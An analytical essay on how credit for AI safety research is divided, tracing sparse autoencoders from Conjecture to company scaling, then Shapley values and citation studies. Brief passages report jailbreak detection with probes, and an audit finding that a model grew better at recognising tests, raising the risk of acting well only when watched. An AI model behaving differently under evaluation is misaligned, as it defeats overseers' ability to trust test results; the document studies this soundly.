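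The near-tie is weaker evidence about the people who came before. Both groups had read *Toy Models of Superposition* and knew Conjecture's result, so their findings were not fully independent. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team deserves credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic was then exploring as one of several approaches. Anthropic had also tried standard dictionary learning and had trouble with overfitting. Anthropic would probably have reached sparse autoencoders without Conjecture, but there is no good way to tell how much later.

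*Toy Models of Superposition* looks harder to replace. Conjecture cited it as the reason for its own work. Yun's group shows that others could think of applying the technique to a transformer, but their paper prompted nothing comparable in the following year. So a company posed the problem, a start-up gave the first convincing demonstration on artificial data, and independent researchers published the first full study on real models, and all of them relied on mathematics from universities.

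### What scaling added

Bricken and colleagues expected the next stage to be expensive. They estimated that an autoencoder for one layer of a large model could need 20 billion parameters and even cost more to train than the model itself. They saw a "silver lining" in this, because the leading AI companies are good at engineering at scale.

Three companies then published papers within about three months. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a large collection of autoencoders for Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models.

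| Date | Work | Institution | Model studied | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Start-up | Artificial data; a small six-layer model | Varied |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Independent | Pythia, 70 million and 410 million parameters | Twice the model's width in the main comparison |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic | One layer, 512 neurons | Up to 131,072 |
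| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | Up to 34 million |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4, size undisclosed | 16 million |
| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | Over 30 million in total, across more than 400 autoencoders |

The feature counts alone are misleading, because large autoencoders tend to have many "dead" features, which never become active. In Anthropic's biggest one, about 65% were dead, which left roughly 12 million in use. In Gao and colleagues' autoencoder, only 7% were dead, so it had about 15 million working features although it was half the size. They changed how training starts and added a term to the loss that makes dead features active again. Without such measures, up to 90% of features were dead.

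They also dropped the penalty on feature strength and kept only the *k* strongest features for each piece of text. This made the autoencoders easier to tune and reconstructed the model's activations more accurately at the same sparsity, and the advantage grew with size. They took the idea from Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, who had published it at the University of Toronto in 2013. An important part of the method used on GPT-4 therefore came from university research done ten years earlier. The penalty also has the side effect of shrinking every feature's strength. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the choice of which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are.

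At this scale the features also became more abstract. Templeton and colleagues found one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. When the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Cunningham's group had already shown that a feature could influence a model's output, but their apostrophe feature would be of little use for addressing deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of a deception feature, since a model needs to represent lying to interpret a novel.

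Scaling also showed that the method was less complete than earlier papers had made it look. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their autoencoder's copy, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the measure those papers had relied on, which compares using the copy with deleting the activations.

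The released tools may have helped other researchers most. Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, more than ten times what OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations to build it, and said they released it because the cost was holding back research outside industry. OpenAI published its code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2, but outsiders could not train autoencoders on GPT-4 or Claude because only the companies had access to the activations.

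None of the three companies looks irreplaceable in scaling the method. If Anthropic had not scaled it, OpenAI would still have had results on GPT-4 a few weeks later. As a group, though, the companies were hard to replace for work on the most capable models. They were easier to replace for open models of moderate size, since researchers at Fudan University released a similar collection of sparse autoencoders for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in October 2024.

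### The doubts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals in a progress update. Later, in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team announced that they were giving this research a lower priority, after asking whether the autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler tools could not.

They tested how well each tool detected harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. The simpler tool was a *linear probe*, a classifier trained directly on a model's activations with labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak it had not seen in training. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the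 probe on the new jailbreaks. Extra training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team did find one benefit. They used the features to notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in a bracket, and cleaned up the data before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned to rely on those differences.

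In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion. They looked for an advantage over ordinary classifiers in settings where they expected and hoped to find one, but found none. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they described being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they had built a strong enough alternative for comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* does list some successes by other groups, including the removal of bias from a classifier, but each was a single example, and the comparisons were of uneven quality.

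Other researchers questioned whether the features are real. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, as Conjecture had in 2022. Three of the four modern designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data.

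Different settings may explain much of why this finding appears to contradict the result that started this line of work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment in which one design recovered 98.4% of the known features when it could use 20 at a time, and 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody knows the right setting for a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features to check against.

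Evidence from steering is also limited, because a successful edit doesn't show how the model reaches its answers when left alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by activating a route that the model did not normally use. Autoencoder features are also not always the best way to steer a model. In one comparison of ways to make a model answer in a chosen language, a simple average of activations scored 84.5 and the autoencoder version scored 42.3, although the two methods worked on different layers.

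Most of these tests involve finding or changing something that people could already name. When labelled examples are available, training a probe takes fewer resources and usually works better. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, as with the base64 features or the stray brackets. Smith and colleagues still found this kind of exploratory work promising, including auditing models. Google later released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as covering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

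Anthropic has used the method in a pre-release audit. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers compared feature activity at different points in training. Some features for fake or suspicious content had grown, which suggested that the model was getting better at recognizing when it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model sometimes behaved worse. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every test. But this is Anthropic's account of its own work, and given Google DeepMind's experience, a simpler method might have found the same thing.

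### Dividing credit for something of uncertain value

People disagree about how much sparse autoencoders have helped, and this affects both how much credit there is and how to divide it. With RLHF, people disagree about how much later it would otherwise have arrived, but nobody doubts that it changed the models.

If the lasting use of sparse autoencoders turns out to be auditing commercial models, Anthropic would deserve a large share of the credit, because it adapted the method to such models and outsiders could not have done so without access to them. If the main benefit is to researchers studying open models, Google DeepMind should get a larger share for paying for tools that others could use, and so should Cunningham's group for working in the open from the beginning. If the main benefit is a better understanding of superposition, much of the credit belongs to work that needed hardly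 any computing.

Sparse autoencoders could also turn out to have taken more effort than they were worth. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much work into them, and researchers could have spent those years improving linear probes instead. On that view, the most influential papers misdirected the most effort, although their writers could not have known this in 2023. Some credit should then go to the people who ran the fair comparisons. Google DeepMind would deserve credit too, because it supplied both the autoencoders and some of the best evidence against relying on them.

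## If the idea and the scaling were both needed, how much credit does each get?

People can agree on all the facts and on what a safety method is worth, yet still divide the credit quite differently between those who thought of it and those who scaled it. Usually, each group's work is worth much more because of the other's, so the total can't easily be split into what each group added separately.

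In an invented example, a university group publishes a method and an AI company makes it work on large models. The result is worth 100 units. Without the company, the idea would have been worth 5, because other researchers would have learned a little from it. Without the university group's idea, the company would have used a cruder substitute worth 40.

### Counterfactual credit

Counterfactual credit has a simple formula:

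counterfactual credit of i = v(everyone) − v(everyone except i)

Here *v* is the value a given set of contributors would produce. The university group gets 100 − 40 = 60, and the company gets 100 − 5 = 95. These add up to 155, but the total to share is only 100.

When contributors are replaceable, their counterfactual credits add up to too little. Nuño Sempere, in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had not invented it, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so each gets zero credit. The same problem arises with blame when people do harm together. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of a dangerous language model, and the first copy does all the damage. If any one of them had not released a copy, the other nine would still have caused the same damage, so each person's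 counterfactual harm is zero.

Rescaling can make 60 and 95 add up to 100, but it doesn't solve the problem, because two zeros add up to zero whatever the multiplier.

Some people don't think the excess is a fault. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) considers two people who save two lives together. Neither could have saved anyone alone, and each would have acted whatever the other did. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, it argues that each should think of their own action as saving two lives. This is hard to fault as a guide to action, since two people would have died if either had stayed at home. But it doesn't help someone who has to divide a single prize between them.

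Sempere thinks the excess can also mislead people about what to do. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project that needs both donations would produce 15 units of good, and each also has a solo project that would produce 10. If each expects the other to back the joint project, each sees a choice between adding 15 and adding 10, so both choose the joint project. Together they produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. This looks more like a coordination failure than an arithmetic mistake, because each is right about what their own $1,000 would do, given the other's choice.

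### The Shapley value

In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint result by giving each contributor the average of what they add across every possible order of arrival.

If the university group arrives first, it adds 5 and the company adds the other 95. If the company arrives first, it adds 40 and the university group adds the other 60. The university group's average is (5 + 60) / 2 = 32.5 and the company's is (40 + 95) / 2 = 67.5, which add up to 100.

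For any number of contributors *n*, the formula is

Shapley value of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set *S* of contributors that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and *s* is the number of members in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*. With three contributors, arriving first and arriving last each have a weight of 1/3, and each of the two ways of arriving second has a weight of 1/6.

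The main argument for this formula is that it is the only one that meets four conditions, which Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, sets out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Equal treatment: two contributors who would add the same amount to every set of others get the same share.
- Linearity: if a project consists of two independent parts, a contributor's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of the parts.
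- Null player: a contributor who would add nothing to any set of others gets nothing.

With only two contributors, the formula gives each one what it could have achieved alone plus half the surplus from working together. Here the surplus is 100 − 5 − 40 = 55, so one gets 5 + 27.5 = 32.5 and the other gets 40 + 27.5 = 67.5.

### When there is competition

If a second university group has the same idea, the result is still worth 100, but losing one of the groups would no longer prevent it. Each group's counterfactual credit therefore drops to zero. The table shows how the shares change with the number of groups and companies, assuming that a second copy of the idea, or a second company able to scale it, adds no value.

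| Who could have taken part | Counterfactual credit, each group | Counterfactual credit, each company | Shapley value, each group | Shapley value, each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, one company | 60 | 95 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| Two groups, one company | 0 | 95 | 11.7 | 76.7 |
| One group, two companies | 60 | 0 | 41.7 | 29.2 |
| Two groups, three companies | 0 | 0 | 19.0 | 20.7 |

The scarcer side gets more credit: the company's share rises from 67.5 to 76.7 if there are two groups, and the group's share rises from 32.5 to 41.7 if there are two companies. The company adds 40 if it arrives before everyone else and 95 otherwise. More groups make it less likely to arrive first, so its share moves closer to 95, its full counterfactual credit. With many groups, all of them together are left with little more than 5, the value of the idea if nobody scales it.

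Sempere has a similar example about hiring. An organisation has a job worth 100 units of good and *n* qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation adds the whole 100 unless it arrives before all the applicants, which happens in one of every *n* + 1 orders, so its share is *n*/(*n* + 1). For seven applicants Sempere gives the organisation 85.71 and each applicant 2.38, but those are the figures for six. For seven they are 87.5 and about 1.79. He also guesses that the general formula is (*n* − 1)/*n*. With only one applicant, that would give the organisation nothing, although he correctly says that the two would split the credit equally.

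The last row of the table resembles the history of sparse autoencoders, which involved two near-simultaneous papers and three companies. The values of 5, 40 and 100 are invented, so the row doesn't estimate what anyone involved deserves. But it shows how a field can produce something valuable even when every participant's counterfactual credit is zero.

Shapley values also give surprising results for people whose work nobody used. In the earlier example of two teams with the same method, the company read only the January paper. The teams still get equal shares, because the March team would have supplied the idea if the January team had not. If the March team had only been following up the January paper, it would get nothing, because it would have had no idea to offer without that paper. A prize committee would probably reject the equal split but might accept giving a follow-up team nothing.

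### Who counts as one contributor?

The formula's answer depends on how the contributors are listed. Suppose we count the company's engineers and its computing division separately, and neither could scale anything without the other. Their combined share rises from 67.5 to 76.7, and the university group's falls from 32.5 to 23.3, although nobody has done anything different. Contributors who need each other therefore gain by splitting up. The opposite is true of contributors who could replace each other, so two university groups with the same idea would get 23.3 between them, but 32.5 if they merged.

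Sempere found the same effect in an example with invented but plausible figures. An Indian state with 10 million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the share to 35%. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at a cost of $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, and the cost rises to $2.20 each. The government's cost is $17 to $18 per vaccination in both cases, so the charity is still far cheaper, although its own cost per vaccination changes by a factor of more than five.

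It is also unclear where the list should end. Ozzie Gooen, who wrote some of the puzzles in Sempere's second post, points out that a rescuer's parents and grandparents were necessary for the rescue too. RLHF uses a formula that two statisticians published in 1952, so a strict accounting would have to consider them. In practice, people count only the contributions made after some convenient date.

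Sempere accepts that this is a weakness. He would like a group's credit always to equal the sum of its members' credits, a property he calls "irrelevance of cabals". But the four conditions already determine the Shapley value, which lacks this property, so no rule can satisfy all five. One solution is to fix a list of individuals and add up their shares, but he finds treating organisations as contributors so convenient that he is reluctant to give it up. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation, though a footnote adds that the result depends on earlier decisions about whether to credit groups or individuals and how to divide them. In a dispute between a university and a company, those decisions may matter as much as the formula.

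Effort doesn't affect the Shapley value either. In one of Sempere's examples, a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and phones Anna, who supplies all the money and does all the work. In another version, Pamela phones Anna but pays half the money and does half the work herself. If the project would never have happened without the phone call, the caller gets half the credit in both versions. People who think having the idea is the easy part will find this hard to accept. Sempere also wants a rule that gives Pamela more credit than Peter, and lists this as one of the things the Shapley value can't do.

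### Past credit and future grants

The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit for past work than to deciding what to fund next. The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection to Sempere's first post, using the example of the two donors. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project. Alice can now add 15 units of good by completing it, or 10 by funding her own project. Her Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5, so if she compares only the shares, she will choose her own project and do less good.

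Ord suggested treating Bob's money as a given and using Shapley values only for people who have not yet decided. Alice is then the only contributor left, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual credit, and she correctly chooses the joint project.

Sempere replies that the disagreement is about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. He argues that if donors always treat other people's commitments as fixed, anyone can exploit them by committing first. For example, an AI company could announce that it will scale its favourite safety method and count on outside funders to pay for the missing pieces. This risk is a good reason to be careful with partners who know how a funder makes decisions, but a weaker reason to ignore work that somebody finished years ago without any such plan.

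Sempere also tests the Shapley value on several of Parfit's cases. In one, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and any four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise the lift. Five people are available, but one of them could save ten other lives elsewhere, alone. That person should obviously go. With Sempere's inputs, the Shapley value is 28 lives for going and 26 for staying. This ranks the two actions correctly, but the difference of two lives badly understates the ten extra people saved by going.

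Commenters on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* found a case where using Shapley values leads to the wrong choice. Three groups could each try to solve a problem, at a cost of 2 and with an independent 50% chance of success. Solving it is worth 8, however many groups succeed. The expected net gain is 4 − 2 = 2 if one group tries, 6 − 4 = 2 if two try, and 7 − 6 = 1 if all three try. With all three trying, each group's Shapley value is 1/3, which is above zero, so all three would go ahead even though one or two would do better. Counterfactual reasoning avoids this because a third group would add only 1 in expected value at a cost of 2.

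A supporter of Shapley values in the thread objected that the groups should compare their options per unit of cost, not just check that a share is positive. But to make that comparison, each group would still need to know what else it could do and what the others will do, and with that information the groups could simply agree on who should try. Three companies each considering whether to scale the same idea would face the same problem, except that competition law and secrecy might prevent them from talking.

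Sempere lists five uses for credit: coordinating with others, rewarding people, punishing them, creating incentives, and dividing the proceeds of past work. He warns that Shapley values are imperfect for the social uses, such as rewards and punishments, where people may care about intentions and what a contributor could have known at the time.

### Worlds that nobody observed

Counterfactual credit requires an estimate of what would have happened without the contributor. The Shapley value requires the outcome for every combination of contributors, but only the combination that includes all of them actually happened. The number of combinations grows from three with two contributors to 1,023 with ten.

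The errors can be large. In the original example, the company's substitute was worth 40. If it was actually worth 10, the university group's Shapley value rises from 32.5 to 47.5, and if it was worth 70, the group's value falls to 17.5. Counterfactual credit is twice as sensitive to this mistake, ranging from 90 down to 30. The averaging in the Shapley value gives some protection against error in a single figure like this one, but it requires other guesses that the group's counterfactual credit does not, such as what the idea would have been worth without the company.

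Sempere admits that having no access to the missing worlds is a weakness. He suggests calculating the Shapley value for each plausible figure and averaging the results, weighted by each figure's likelihood. This is sensible, though an average alone would hide that the group might deserve 17.5 or 47.5. The method also assumes that there is a right answer that people would find if they knew the missing values.

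### When causes multiply

The idea and the scaling may not have separate shares of the credit. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), makes an argument about genes and environment that also applies to research credit. Every organism develops through the action of its genes in a particular series of environments, and Lewontin argued that when causes interact in this way, there may be no answer to how much each contributed. Doctors can still ask whether a patient's disorder comes from a gene or from the environment when either could have caused it. Similarly, if two people each lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid, but counting doesn't help if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

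The philosopher Elliott Sober developed this argument in his 1988 paper *Apportioning Causal Responsibility*. Two forces pushing the same object each contribute a definite amount, because their effects add up and each would have the same effect without the other. When causes don't combine like this, there may be no fact about how much each contributed.

Suppose a new idea makes training 4 times as effective, and a company then uses 25 times as much computing. The result is 100 times as good as before, a gain of 99. If we count the idea first, it adds 3 and the computing adds 96. If we count the computing first, it adds 24 and the idea adds 75. No further fact settles whether the idea contributed 3 or 75.

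The Shapley value takes the average, which gives the idea 39 of the 99 units, or 39%. But people often measure AI progress in doublings. The idea's fourfold gain is 2 doublings and scaling's 25-fold gain is about 4.6, whichever comes first, so the Shapley value gives the idea 30%. The two results differ only because the unit changed. Anyone who uses the Shapley value has to choose a unit first, and none of the four conditions helps with that choice.

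Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's examples from farming and population genetics for not distinguishing statistical effects from measurable factors. Northcott agrees that the statistical technique Lewontin attacked is a poor guide to how much causes matter, but thinks a better measure is available. So people can define the strength of a cause even when causes interact, but there are several reasonable definitions, and they give different answers.

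### Ideas that depend on computing power

Researchers can retrain a model without a particular innovation to see what it contributed, a test they can't run on a university's role in history. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did this for innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and measured how much each one reduced the computing needed to reach the same accuracy. The study concerns capabilities rather than safety, but it measured the kind of interaction that worried Lewontin.

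The most important comparison was between the transformer and the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, the study estimated that even an early transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. The idea became more valuable because companies bought more chips, without anyone having to improve it, so both the inventors and the companies could claim credit for the increase.

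The study also found that the separate contributions combined to more than the total gain, as counterfactual credits do in the invented example. Removing recent improvements one at a time, including the change from LSTMs to early transformers, and multiplying their effects gave a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain from all of them together was only 7.9 times. The study compares this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run even worse there than in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

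To divide up the progress to 2023, the study multiplied three gains: 352 times from moving to early transformers, 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 times from the other innovations it counted. The product is about 3,360. The study then reported the shares on a logarithmic scale, which is the same as counting doublings, and the transformer got 72%. That scale is reasonable for gains that multiply, but the shares depend on it. Applying the Shapley formula to the multipliers themselves gives the transformer about 48%.

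The choice of baseline also matters. The study considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Someone crediting the people who build these models could therefore report rapid progress or none, depending on the comparison.

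These figures are uncertain. Those for 2023 are extrapolated a very long way from scaling experiments whose largest transformer had about 29 million parameters. A 25% change in either direction to the study's estimate of how differently the two designs scale moved the total to as little as 485 times or as much as 35,860 times. The growth rate of zero also depends on assuming that mixture of experts always doubles efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites estimates of 7 and 20 times at large scale and suggests that this gain grows with computing too. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew within the range the experiments tested, so that finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

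*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses two simple equations to show what is at stake. Let *C* be the capability of AI systems, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing used in training. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

so that better algorithms help by the same proportion however much computing there is. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

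Under the second equation, better algorithms help only if there is enough computing to use them. Suppose that *A* and *T* both rise from 1 to 10. Capability rises from 1 to 100 under either equation, so the start and end values alone can't show which is true. Better algorithms alone would have raised capability to 10 under the first equation but would not have raised it at all under the second. The Shapley value divides the gain of 99 equally in the first case, and gives algorithms 45 and computing 54 in the second. If gains are counted in doublings instead, algorithms get half the credit under the first equation and a quarter under the second.

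The paper also suggests that one reason so many innovations work best at large scale is that researchers were looking for them there. With little computing power, nobody would have had much reason to look for algorithms that need a lot of it, or any way to check that they worked. Researchers might have found methods that suit small training runs instead. This is a problem for every formula in this section, because each one depends on what the idea would have been worth without the scaling, and without the scaling the researchers might have had a different idea.

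An idea's value also depends on when someone discovers it. Forethought points out that an algorithm that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if someone discovered it later, when training runs were larger. Judged by the size of the gain, the later discoverer would get more credit, which seems unfair to anyone who has a good idea early. This is one reason to measure credit by time gained instead.

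There is much less evidence about safety methods. Removing dangerous knowledge with GRAM worked better as the models grew, which suggests that at least some safety methods depend on scale in a similar way. RLHF belongs to post-training, where Forethought considers the question deeply uncertain and knows of no study that cleanly measures how gains change with compute. Some gains may even reverse with scale, as in a claim Forethought cites that filtering training data improves small models but makes the largest ones worse. If a safety method behaved like that, its originators would get credit after a small experiment and lose it after tests on larger models.

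### A fair rule or a fact?

The Shapley value doesn't answer Lewontin's objection. In the original example, 55 of the 100 units exist only because the university group and the company both took part. The two were equally necessary for those 55 units, so the formula gives each of them half. That is a good reason to call an equal split fair, but it isn't evidence that each of them caused half.

Another possible rule is to divide the 100 in proportion to what each could have achieved alone, which gives the university group 11 and the company 89. This rule is also easy to defend, since a company that could have managed fairly well without its partner would have a strong bargaining position. It fails Shapley's linearity condition, but few people arguing about research credit would reject it for that reason.

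A convention may be enough if people accept it in advance. A university and a company could agree to divide a prize by Shapley value before either knew how much it would contribute. Once they know their contributions, each can calculate which rule favours it, and the company in this example would gain 21 units by insisting on proportional shares.

The university group adds 5 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so the facts are consistent with any share between 5 and 60, but not with a share of 80. The width of that range equals the surplus. If the company's substitute had been worth 95 instead of 40, there would have been no surplus, and the university group would have added 5 in either order, so the choice between rules would have made no difference. It is therefore useful to find out how good the substitute was before arguing about formulas.

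## What do citation counts capture?

The formulas for dividing credit require estimates of what would have happened without each contributor, whereas anyone can look up a citation count. In AI safety research, companies have much higher counts. Researchers also cite papers because the authors are well known or the papers are already widely cited, so the higher counts don't show that companies had the ideas.

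### Safety papers at eleven institutions

Strauss, Moure and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors at five companies or six American universities. They then used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. This category covers bias, privacy and security as well as alignment (getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions).

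Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided them by *fractional authorship*. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half the paper and half its citations. Every author counts equally and towards only one institution. The totals leave out the shares of authors from outside the eleven institutions, which reduces them to 438 safety papers for the universities and 255 for the companies.

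By this method, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues present the safety results as a chart, and give exact figures for each institution's generative AI research as a whole, including safety:

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
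| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |

Anthropic ranks below five of the universities in this table but above all of them on safety, because so much of its research is about safety. The companies lead because their papers get more citations each, but by number of safety papers, only Google DeepMind is ahead of every university. Strauss and colleagues found that, even after accounting for topic, a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times as high.

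A single paper can change the ranking. The InstructGPT paper is missing from the citation data, apparently because the dataset contains only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Strauss and colleagues put its citations at 13,000, which is more than MIT's 607 papers have combined. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

Citations can also make a small amount of work look like a lot. The companies' nine papers on medical topics had 1,239 citations, while the universities' 53 papers had 880.

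The sample omits some of the people with the strongest claims to have originated safety methods. It starts in 2020, so it leaves out Knox and Stone's work and the 2017 RLHF paper. It also includes no independent institutions, so Conjecture and Cunningham's group receive no credit for sparse autoencoders. Companies can be missing from the data too. OpenAlex, the public database that supplied most of the papers, contains none of Anthropic's, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect those from the company's website.

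Fractional authorship also divides credit poorly when one side had the idea and the other scaled it. Suppose a professor has an idea and nine company engineers make it work on a large model. The university gets a tenth of the credit for their joint paper, however much the idea mattered. The shares add up to the whole, as Shapley values do, but only because the method assumes that every author contributed equally. It also gives no credit to earlier papers that the joint paper built on.

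### Famous researchers or company resources?

Companies hire many of the most-cited researchers, who would probably have attracted a lot of citations at a university too. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) tried to separate the effect of the company from the effect of the people it hires. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations after five years, and papers without it averaged 38.

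Yue identified 3,965 researchers who had published while affiliated with both a university and a company, and compared papers that the same person wrote with different teams in the same year. Joelle Pineau, for example, was a professor at McGill University and a research executive at Facebook. In 2018 she worked with industry colleagues on a paper about problems in reinforcement learning research, and with university colleagues on papers about treating cancer in mice and controlling a smart wheelchair. Her ability was the same across these papers, so it can't explain why one did better than another.

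Among these researchers, the averages were much closer, at 41 citations with company involvement and 24 without. After Yue adjusted for the university, the experience of the other team members and differences in citation rates between fields, company involvement raised citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the statistical model. As a rough guide, an increase of that size would take a paper from 38 citations to between 43 and 55, far short of 115. Yue attributes most of the original gap to companies employing researchers whose work already attracted more citations.

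Yue attributes the rest to company resources such as data, computing and engineers. The 12% to 44% is a net figure, because companies also steer researchers towards topics that suit the business, which can make their work less useful to other scientists. As expected if resources are the cause, the effect was larger at companies with more resources, measured by the number of other papers the company published that year. The effect was also larger for more highly cited papers, at 16% for the 90th percentile of citations and 7% for the 10th.

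The same patterns could also appear because a big company's name draws attention to a paper. Yue compared papers by the same researcher, but they still had different employers' names on them. Researchers may also take their most promising projects to the team with the most computing power. Yue reports tests of alternative explanations, but only randomly assigning researchers to employers would fully settle the matter.

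*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* supports the point about hiring. It finds that young, highly cited academics at leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry. Their work also tends to become less novel and less influential after they move, which seems to conflict with Yue's result. Part of the fall could be regression to the mean, because if companies hire people just after their best papers, their next papers will usually do less well wherever they are written. Yue also studied a different group, mostly established researchers who had kept a university post.

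Citation totals are a poor measure of what a company added. If most of a company's citation lead over universities comes from hiring, its researchers would have earned much of that credit for a university had they stayed.

### Are university papers more original?

A high citation count doesn't show that an idea was new. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't account for originality, and that academics often establish the concepts that companies then apply and refine.

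*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) measured both citations and novelty in papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Among papers published in 2015, those by industry teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. Academic teams scored higher on novelty, and their median score in 2020 was 2.8 times that of industry teams. Both advantages remained after controls for field, team size, seniority and prestige.

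The novelty score is based on each paper's reference list. In the original version of this method, researchers take every pair of journals in the list and calculate

z = (times the pair appears together − times expected by chance) / standard deviation

where the expected number comes from simulations that shuffle the citations. If a pair appears together in 20 papers, and chance would give 50 with a standard deviation of 10, then z is −3, so the combination is unusual. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs have very low scores.

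A paper can therefore score highly because its references come from distant fields, even if it only applies a standard technique to, say, hospital records. A paper introducing a new training method could score badly if it cited only other work on machine learning. Universities have medical schools and physics departments, and Yue found that company involvement made researchers less likely to work on medicine, biochemistry or physics. This difference in subject may explain some of the universities' lead in novelty.

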